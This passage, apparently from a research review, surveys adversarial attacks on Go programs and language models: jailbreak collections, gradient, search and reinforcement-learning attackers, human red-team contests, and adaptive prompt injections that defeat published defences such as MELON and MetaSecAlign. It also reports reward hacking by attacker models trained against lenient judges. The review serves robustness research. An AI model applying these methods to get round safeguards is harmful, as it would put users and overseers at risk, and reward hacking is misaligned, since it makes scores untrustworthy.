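Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes him as saying that the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

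Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another top program. The trained attacker won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against a third program, ELF OpenGo. Its search predicted the replies KataGo would make, but these programs replied differently. Pelrine could adapt the general idea to each opponent.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years before their work, despite KataGo's popularity. A forecast based on past games would have given the attack almost no weight, and it would have been accurate for those years. After publication, other people used rings to beat several programs, and online players found new arrangements that worked. Like technique D in the four-technique example, the ring attack was absent from the records until somebody published it.

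Some optimized attacks are harder to learn. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce a later version of the ring attack, but only three to reproduce another. A different attack did not use a ring, and he could copy it only when KataGo did no search.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the attack by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from ring positions, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version using a moderate amount of search. After more training, the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

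Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. They alternately trained KataGo and an attacker for nine rounds. They also built a new program that used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

| Repaired program | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as share of program's |
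|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
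| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker from which the new one started.

KataGo learned to resist the attacks it trained on. Its developers added both December attacks to the training positions in February 2024, and by May the ring attack's success had fallen from 65 to 3 percent and the gift attack's from 91 percent to zero. The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. But the repairs did not steadily increase the training needed for new attacks. The larger ring attack took only 293 processor-days of further training, compared with about 1,100 for each of the two previous ring attacks on repaired versions.

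A failed attack can mislead a tester. When the nine-round program searched 4,096 positions per move, the attacker from the last round won 59 percent of games, but two new attackers won only 4 and 5 percent. Those two had won 81 and 91 percent when the program searched 512. A tester with only their results would have thought the program fairly safe when it had time to search. More rounds might have helped, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

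The transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 positions. However, the transformer had much less training than KataGo, and the attacker that beat it 78 percent of the time had used far more computing than the transformer had.

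Ryan Li, a professional Go player, exposed a different weakness in the transformer by beating it with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same opening until its developer added examples of it to the training. A test based on human games could have found this weakness, while the attacker trained against the transformer used rings instead.

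Later work has made programs harder to exploit without making them safe. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolution with a transformer, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable to rings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied population of opponents helped in a fighting game, but a newly trained attacker still beat every program more than half the time. People could also win fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. *GARIP* (2026) changes self-play so that the program learns relative to a running average of its past play. This made programs harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, but ordinary self-play did best in a smaller game.

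### When success is harder to judge

Tseng and colleagues consider Go unusually favourable for defence, because the programs are so strong, attackers have few possible moves, and resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. They expect more open-ended systems to be harder to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. There is some reason to think so, since KataGo learned by playing against itself, while a language model learns from text by many people. Either way, the ring attack shows that a program can perform excellently on average and be used by experts for years while there is still a reliable way to beat it.

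The training method is harder to apply to language models because it depends on knowing which attacks succeeded. The Go attacker played about a million games, and the rules determined who won each one. Suppose an attacker targeting a language model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and an automatic judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes. In 100,000 attempts, the judge will record about 100 real successes and 1,000 false ones, so training will mostly reward failures that the judge misclassified. OpenAI and other developers that train attackers against language models face this problem.

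Even in Go, training led to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what it was meant to measure. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging out games until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the software scored the unfinished board. Counting these games as losses cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59 to 22 percent. The stalling stopped only when the researchers made the penalty worse than that for any ordinary loss.

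KataGo was also frozen, so it could not adapt between games. The operator of a live system could block suspicious users or update the defence while an attacker is still learning, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind. But an attacker may be able to train on a public system and use the resulting attack against a private one. People have already done this in Go, using the ring attack to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

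## Jailbreaks collected from users and jailbreaks found by algorithms

People were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022, and in 2023 researchers began publishing programs that search for them. Published success rates for both kinds of jailbreak depend heavily on which answers a human or automated judge counts as harmful.

### What people shared online

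For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted these jailbreaks, 79 percent did so only once, but 28 continued posting them for more than 100 days. One Discord user shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, refining them and adapting them to newer models.

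To test the jailbreaks, the researchers grouped them by similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, answered 41 percent of the questions with no jailbreak, 69 percent with an average jailbreak and nearly all of them with the best one. Some of the questions asked for legal or financial advice, which helps explain why the model answered so many without a jailbreak.

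After OpenAI updated the model in November 2023, 71 percent of the tested jailbreaks worked less than 10 percent of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed 5 percent of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48 to 78 percent, and changing 10 percent raised it to 86 percent. The update seems to have blocked specific prompts more than the methods behind them, so a tester who replayed the collection word for word would have overestimated how well the update worked.

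The collection also misses some attacks and includes others late. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked people not to post it publicly, where OpenAI might notice. Estimating the threat distribution also requires knowing how often people used each jailbreak, which a count of posts doesn't show.

### Tactics from chat logs

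Chat logs fill part of this gap, because they include jailbreaks that nobody chose to publish. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched two large public collections of chatbot logs for single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly protected model, read about 200 of them, and drew up a list of 35 tactics. GPT-4 then marked known tactics in all the prompts and described new ones, recording 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 distinct tactics, though the count depends on how strictly "similar" is defined.

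The researchers also compared human jailbreaks with prompts written by PAIR, a program in which one language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and revises the attack. They found 510 distinct tactics in 666 human jailbreaks from the Shen collection and 162 in 400 PAIR prompts. The human jailbreaks also combined more tactics per prompt, with an average of 6.6 compared with 4.6 for PAIR.

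To turn the list into an attacker, called WildTeaming, Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using a few randomly chosen tactics. Two filters discarded rewrites that had drifted off the subject or become harmless. WildTeaming takes its tactics from records of real users but combines them at random, so the mix of attacks it produces is not an estimate of what users will try.

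They tested it against three optimizers, PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from human-written jailbreaks, and GCG searches for strings of characters that make a model comply.

| Target | Attacker | Found a successful attack | Average for one to five different attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% |
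| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 89.9% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | WildTeaming | 79.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | PAIR | 78.6% | 44.9% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each attacker 30 tries per request. They calculated how often it found at least one successful attack, at least two different ones, and so on up to five, then averaged the five rates. An attacker that always found one attack and never a second would score 20 percent, which is almost exactly AutoDAN's result.

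WildTeaming and PAIR were about equally good at finding a single attack, with a difference on GPT-4 of two requests out of 159. WildTeaming found more varied attacks. The test of variety favored it, because it draws new tactics for every attempt while PAIR revises one attack until it works. Still, a developer who wants to fix more than one weakness needs that variety.

### Searching with gradients and rewards

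GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, appeared in 2023. It adds a suffix s to a harmful request x and looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to start its answer with a chosen agreeable opening y:

maximize log P(y | x, s), over all suffixes s of a fixed length.

The program starts with an arbitrary suffix. It uses the model's gradient to estimate which replacements at each position would make the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably, tries a sample of the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The objective doesn't measure how natural the suffix looks, and the results are usually gibberish. It also covers only the opening of the answer, so a model can begin agreeably and still refuse.

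An attacker needs a copy of the model and a lot of time to compute these gradients. Jiang and colleagues estimated that generating 30 candidates for a single request would take about 15 hours on one high-end graphics processor. All 159 requests would take about 100 days, so the table has no variety score for GCG.

Training an attacker with rewards requires only the target's replies. The attacker in the 2022 DeepMind experiment described in the opening section learned this way, but it ended up using the same word in most of its questions.

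Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by splitting the task in two. A language model first produces a long list of goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success. If the goal is to make an assistant urge the user to exercise, the test is whether the reply urges exercise. A second model then learns to write attacks for these goals through reinforcement learning, and its reward is the probability that a judge model answers yes to the test question. For unsafe content, half the reward comes from this judge and half from OpenAI's general moderation filter.

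Giving the attacker different goals was not enough to make its tactics differ. It scored well on the usual measures of diversity, but the researchers noticed that it relied on a few tricks. They therefore had it write several attacks in a row, with the earlier ones in its context, and rewarded each attack for succeeding and for differing in style from those before it. They report that this produced considerably more varied attacks than earlier methods did, with high success rates.

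This attacker also relies partly on recorded human attacks. Beutel and colleagues took many of its goals from attempts by human red teamers, which rarely worked on current models but covered a wide range of harmful subjects. They also rewarded the attacker for staying close to an example attack. They did not use gradient search because real users, even hostile ones, would be unlikely to write the prompts it produces. However, suffixes found this way on open models do work to some extent on commercial ones.

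### How newer models fare

The targets in these experiments are long out of date. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organization FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026 on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote most of them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact texts in circulation.

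They then tested 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 combinations guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one of five subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
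| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so public techniques could still break two of the four models over three years after people started posting them.

The zeros are encouraging for the other two companies, but they don't rule out working jailbreaks. The blocks can form more than 100 million different jailbreaks. If the 1,000 random ones were a fair sample, 0.3 percent of the total, or 300,000 jailbreaks, could still work. The test also excluded all methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses or internals, including GCG.

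Published search methods are also becoming easier to reuse. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 papers on jailbreaks into working code, in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of the papers, the agents had only the text to work from. The average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published one, although individual attacks differed by up to 20 points. An optimized attack can therefore be publicly available for reuse on the day its paper comes out.

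### Hired attackers with half an hour

In 2024, automated attacks had single-digit percentage success rates against several new defences. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red teamers to attack four of these defences, all built on the same small model, Llama-3-8B. The red teamers used an ordinary chat window and could converse for up to 30 minutes. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person started from scratch. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

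The human attackers succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, succeeded much less often on the three defences where Li and colleagues could run them. Even when a request counted as broken if any of the six worked, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher. Against the fourth defence, CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4 percent of the time, while its developers had reported a success rate of zero for automated attacks. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly because they come from different set-ups.

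The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence would better resist human attacks. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than a defence called RR, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR.

The team published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. They come from paid professionals who were told to attack, nearly all of whom had tested several leading models before, so the conversations are better evidence of what a skilled person can do than of what ordinary users try.

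### More skill or more turns?

Besides their skill, the people in this study had the advantage of sending several messages, while the automated attacks each sent only one. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 92 percent took more than one turn. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available.

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) condensed each of the published human conversations into a single message. These messages succeeded between 70.6 and 95.9 percent of the time on four ordinary models, including GPT-4o, and on some models they did better than the original conversations. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, since each conversation's combined score was the best of three condensed formats. The results still suggest that the attacks did not need to build up gradually over several messages,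 and that people may have needed the conversation mainly to work out what to write.

Automated attackers also do better with more turns. *MultiBreak* found this when it compared single messages with conversations that had the same goals, and *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86 percent success with five turns and 35 percent with one. But more turns also give the attacker more tries. Five independent attempts that each worked 35 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 88 percent of cases, slightly more than *AutoAdv* achieved. Attempts on the same request are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, so the conversation probably did help, but these two figures don't show how much.

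Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, controlled for this by giving five multi-turn attackers the same number of exchanges and the same judges. The table shows their success rates against GPT-5:

| Attacker | Own budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges agree | Ten exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
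| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranked last when each attack was scored by its own standards, but second when all were tested under equal conditions. Most of the apparent success of Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door came from lenient judges. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which did best in the last column, both write each message after reading the target's replies.

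Zhang and colleagues also attacked Llama-3-8B, the model underneath the four defences in the human study. With up to 50 exchanges and three judges, the best program succeeded on 59.5 percent of requests. The hired attackers had a higher success rate, even against versions with extra defences. The comparison is only rough, because the requests and judges differed and up to three people in the human study could spend half an hour each. It still suggests that skill or persistence, as well as the number of turns, contributed to the human attackers' success in 2024.

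Later attackers may have closed some of the gap. *SEMA* (2026) describes a program that learns multi-turn attacks by reward, without a collection of jailbreaks or a list of human strategies, although its language model had already learned from human writing. The program first learns to write usable conversations from its own output, and is then rewarded for attacks that keep to the original harmful goal. It writes all its messages before the target replies to any of them, and had the highest first-attempt success rates in the paper's tests.

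### Imitation first, then reward

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, tested what records add by training an attacker with and without them. The full version has three stages:

- **Imitation.** The attacker learns from 2,000 examples based on WildTeaming prompts. The researchers chose prompts that differed as much as possible, and a language model wrote new attacks modelled on them, with a plan for each.
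- **Exploration.** The attacker earns rewards for prompts that keep to the harmful goal and differ from its other attempts. It does not yet face a target.
- **Attack.** It earns rewards for success against a target that the researchers have deliberately weakened, then against less weakened versions.

The examples in the first stage come from real users only indirectly, since one language model recombined the users' tactics and another then imitated the result. Choosing varied examples also removed most information about which tactics were common.

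The weakened targets let the attacker succeed often enough to learn. The attacker makes six attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt with the group's average, so the attacker learns nothing about what works when all six fail. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, only 0.6 percent of groups contain a success, compared with 47 percent if one in ten succeeds. When Guo and colleagues trained directly against the normal target, the rewards did not rise steadily.

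In the last stage, a failed attack gets a reward of 0, and a successful one gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the others in its group. The most unusual attack can average as much reward as the most typical one while succeeding half as often. This counteracts mode collapse, the tendency to repeat one successful trick. As in the mixed objective described earlier, the attacker is also penalized for moving too far from a reference model.

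Averaged over eight models, the full attacker succeeded on 65.2 percent of HarmBench requests. Without the imitation stage, it reached 55.9 percent, still ahead of the best earlier method at 52.3 percent. The benefit of imitation varied by target:

| Target | With imitation | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% |
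| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% | 91.5% |

Imitation raised both the success rate and the variety of attacks. Exploration mainly reduced the number of tries needed and had little effect on the overall success rate. The final stage raised the success rate but reduced variety. The version without imitation needed slightly fewer tries per success (1.7 compared with 2.1), so it seems to have learned a narrower set of attacks that worked either quickly or not at all.

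The variety scores deserve some caution because they measure similarity of wording and meaning, much as the training reward did, so an attacker can learn to score well on them without using more techniques. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that safety classifiers can easily detect the attacks. They did not test whether imitation made the attacks more like those of real users, so the experiment supports using records as a starting point for a search, but not as a way to make the search realistic.

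### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

If new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of older techniques, a tester could find new ones by breaking recorded attacks into parts and trying combinations that nobody has used yet. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) argues for this approach to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads. It says attackers win "by recombining components" and treats untried combinations as hypotheses for red teams to test.

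This would change the four-technique example from the opening section, where an attacker that stayed close to the records could never use technique D because its recorded share was zero. If D combines two recorded parts, an attacker that mixes parts will sometimes produce it. The 5,688 tactics from the chat logs can form about 16 million pairs, and if each of the 16,854 prompts used six tactics, the prompts would contain at most 1.6 percent of those pairs.

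People combine jailbreaking techniques. The chat logs contained six tactics per prompt, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found several techniques in most attempts at a jailbreaking challenge. Combining parts of existing attacks can also produce stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues built an attacker from parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, and it beat both on 19 of 21 models.

Jiang and colleagues trained a model on requests disguised with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, along with plain harmful requests and harmless ones. New attacks made the same way succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent against a model trained without safety examples. Jailbreaks from the Shen collection succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent, so the protection carried over to prompts from another source, though less completely. But both collections come from the early years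 of chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on old tactics protects against later attacks.

Some attacks use parts that the records lacked. Jiang and colleagues mined only single-message conversations, so their list could not include tactics that depend on the order of several messages. Li and colleagues' red teamers relied heavily on multi-turn attacks in the same year. GCG's suffixes are another example, since they aren't made from anything a user would recognize as a tactic.

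Even with the right blocks, an attacker's success depends heavily on how they are combined. In the FAR.AI tests, 6.3 percent of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77 percent of those guided by experts. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8 and 46 percent. A tester who combined blocks at random would badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the same ones. Experts and random search tended to succeed on the same models and subjects, which Timm and colleagues take as a sign that experts exploit the same weaknesses more effectively. But both used the same 67 blocks, so neither could have found a weakness that required a different block.

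The claim is also easy to make true by defining the parts broadly. If one of them is "role-play", a great many new jailbreaks will contain it, just as many different intrusions fall under a single heading in MITRE's catalogue. A fair test would fix the list of parts using jailbreaks from before a certain date, then check how well it describes successful later ones. It should also include harmless prompts, because Shen and colleagues found that many jailbreaks closely resemble ordinary requests to play a character. If the list describes the harmless prompts just as well, it is too vague to help a tester anticipate attacks.

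## People and programs attacking the same AI systems

The attackers hired in 2024 beat six automated methods, but a program adapted to the defence it faces might do much better. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers who test a defence against an optimizer usually run a generic algorithm from an earlier paper unchanged. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks by people and by adapted programs on the same defended systems. Six months earlier, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) had compared manual and automated attacks on a public practice platform. People did better in the October study and automation did better in the earlier one, but much of that difference comes from what each team counted.

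### One loop and four attackers

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate prompts, scores them by how the target responds, selects the most promising ones, and updates its approach before proposing more. The team built or recruited four attackers that follow this loop:

| Attacker | What it proposes | How it scores a candidate | What it updates |
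|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Replacements for small pieces of a prompt | How likely the target is to give the wanted answer | The prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts from a language model | A formula written for each defence | The language model itself |
| Search | Rewritten versions of earlier attempts | Comments and a mark from 1 to 10 by a critic model | A pool of good attempts |
| People | Whatever a contestant types | An automatic check, plus what the contestant sees | The contestant's own ideas |

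The gradient attacker is GCG, which the team used against only one defence. They consider gradient methods still unreliable for language models, because a small change in wording can change the answer unpredictably.

The reinforcement learning attacker gets five tries in a session and, after each one, sees the target's reply and its own score. It runs 32 sessions on each task, and training then makes it more likely to repeat what worked in the best sessions. It also reads the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

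The search attacker needs the critic model because a pass-or-fail result alone would give it no guidance before its first success. It groups its attempts by length and variety and keeps the best one in each group, so that one successful style doesn't crowd out the rest. It could query the target up to 800 times.

The team collected human attacks through an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed a text, watched the AI agent's reasoning and actions as it read it, and tried again. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, so contestants who had already succeeded had a reason to try shorter texts.

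### Twelve defences that had looked safe

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Three reword or rearrange the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Another three train the model on examples of attacks, four add a filter meant to detect attacks, and two use a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

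MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, is a typical case. Its developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a static set of attacks. In AgentDojo, an AI agent handles tasks involving email, calendars and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. The search attacker succeeded 96 percent of the time on the same benchmark. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks.

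The next table compares AgentDojo's static attack with the search on two ordinary models, with and without added defences:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
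| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used the static set to test a new defence on that model would therefore measure a perfect result even if the defence did nothing. PromptGuard, for instance, would get a perfect result on the static set, but the search succeeded 75 percent of the time both with and without it.

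Some defences helped a little. Spotlighting, a prompt-based defence that marks off the text the model should trust, cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences add no robustness. That drop is larger than chance would normally produce on about 80 tasks. PIGuard, a filter, resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed 39 percent of its users' tasks instead of 74 percent.

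Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker had a description of how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. Without a description of MELON, the search attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time on the model Llama 3.3, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. When the team gave it a full description, it soon wrote instructions that applied only if the agent was not summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

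The 12 defences are not a fair sample. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injected instruction can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks. The results therefore apply to defences that let an agent decide what to do after reading the attacker's text.

The same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks appeared in tests of newer models a year later. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called Pictionary, which turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, since models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 without this defence, seven fixed attack templates succeeded 1.5 percent of the time on AgentDojo. Attacks by two adaptive programs and a group of experts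 reached a combined 97.6 percent on the benchmark's banking tasks. With Pictionary, the combined figure fell to 9.5 percent. The fixed templates could hardly have revealed this large difference, because their success rate fell only from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Part of the gap between 1.5 and 97.6 percent comes from the different selection of tasks and from counting the best of many attacks.

### High scores without real attacks

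The reinforcement learning attacker was also prone to reward hacking. In one test of StruQ, a defence that trains the model on attacks, the attacker could choose both the phrase it had to make the target say and the text around that phrase. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a string they have just read over and over. This earned a high score but gave no information about StruQ.

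Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, since an attacker can also learn to fool an automatic judge. The contest had a milder version of this problem, as its automatic check sometimes failed and human judges had to settle appeals.

The attacker did learn when trained against Data Sentinel, another of the defences. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attacker's first attempts were simple and failed. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that presented its own task as a clarification of the user's. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped during the long stretch of failures and reported that the defence worked.

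### The comparison on 29 scenarios

Either people or programs could plausibly have won. Simple gradient algorithms fool image classifiers far more reliably than people can, but people still devise most of the best attacks in ordinary computer security. Nasr and colleagues had results from both the search attacker and the contest for 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and, in most cases, a defence.

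| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | Less than the search |

The first row compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded. If 100 people each have an independent 5 percent chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed 99 percent of the time, so a group can get a perfect score even if its members are weak attackers individually. Repeating the program's search would also raise its score. Four runs, each with an independent 69 percent chance of breaking a scenario, would together break 99 percent of scenarios. Real runs would not be fully independent, but Nasr and colleagues report that they vary a lot and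 expect restarts to help significantly.

Counting queries has the same problem. The best contestants needed as few as 50 queries, but if 200 people each send 50, the target has received 10,000. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

The individual results are a fairer comparison, but they cover only three contestants. The best contestant broke about 22 scenarios and the search broke 20, a difference that could easily be luck. These three were also unusual in attempting every scenario, and they didn't spend the same effort on each one.

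The contestants and the search also had different information and aims. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence, while the search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Contestants also had to get the agent to finish the user's own task, which the search could ignore. Nasr and colleagues dropped that requirement when counting successes, but contestants had still been trying to meet it.

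The success rates for individual submissions are even harder to interpret. For five defences, contestants attacked the same task with and without the defence on six models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence switched on. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate rose from 29 to 44 percent when Spotlighting was active. The defence probably did not help the attackers that much. Because the scoring rewarded short texts, a contestant with a working attack could keep resubmitting it with a few words removed, and each version would count as another success. MELON was the exception and lowered the rate for five of the six models, although contestants eventually got past it too.

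### What counts as human effort

Contestants also differ from one another much more than copies of a program do. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says that attacking AI agents now takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are both able and willing to try. The average contestant from 2024 therefore doesn't represent the average contestant from 2026 well, and neither represents criminals well.

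Measuring working time would help compare people with programs. The red teaming of Pictionary took seven experts 144 hours, or about 21 hours each. It cost about $20,000, as much as the prizes for the whole contest that Nasr and colleagues held, or about $139 per hour of work. But the main results combine the experts' attacks with those of the two programs, so readers can't tell from them whether the experts or the programs found more per dollar.

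Any result about whether humans or programs are stronger attackers also goes out of date quickly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that beat human red teamers at prompt injection, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports a similar result for an Anthropic system.

### The Crucible data

Mulla and colleagues had a much larger set of attacks but less control over who made them. They work for Dreadnode, a security company. Its free website, Crucible, lets people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a language model to reveal a secret string. The data cover 30 challenges, 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or write a program that sent the prompts.

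The headline result is a success rate of 69.5 percent for automated attacks and 47.6 percent for manual ones. These are not shares of attempts, which succeeded only 1.97 percent of the time. The unit is one user's whole effort on one challenge, and the effort succeeds if the user ever solves it. The paper describes automation in different units in different places:

| Unit | Number in the data | Automated | Overall success |
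|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 214,271 | About 29%, by the estimate below | 1.97% |
| Session | 19,823 | 4.4% | Not given |
| One user on one challenge | About 6,600 | 5.2% | 48.8% |

The 5.2 percent matches 347 of the roughly 6,600 combinations of user and challenge, although Mulla and colleagues call it a share of attacks in one place and a share of users in another. The automated share of attempts must be much higher. They report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, which would add up to nearly twice the total number of attempts in the data. Their average of 8.0 per manual session is plausible and accounts for about 152,000 attempts, which leaves around 63,000 for the automated sessions, or 72 each.

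### Sorting people from programs

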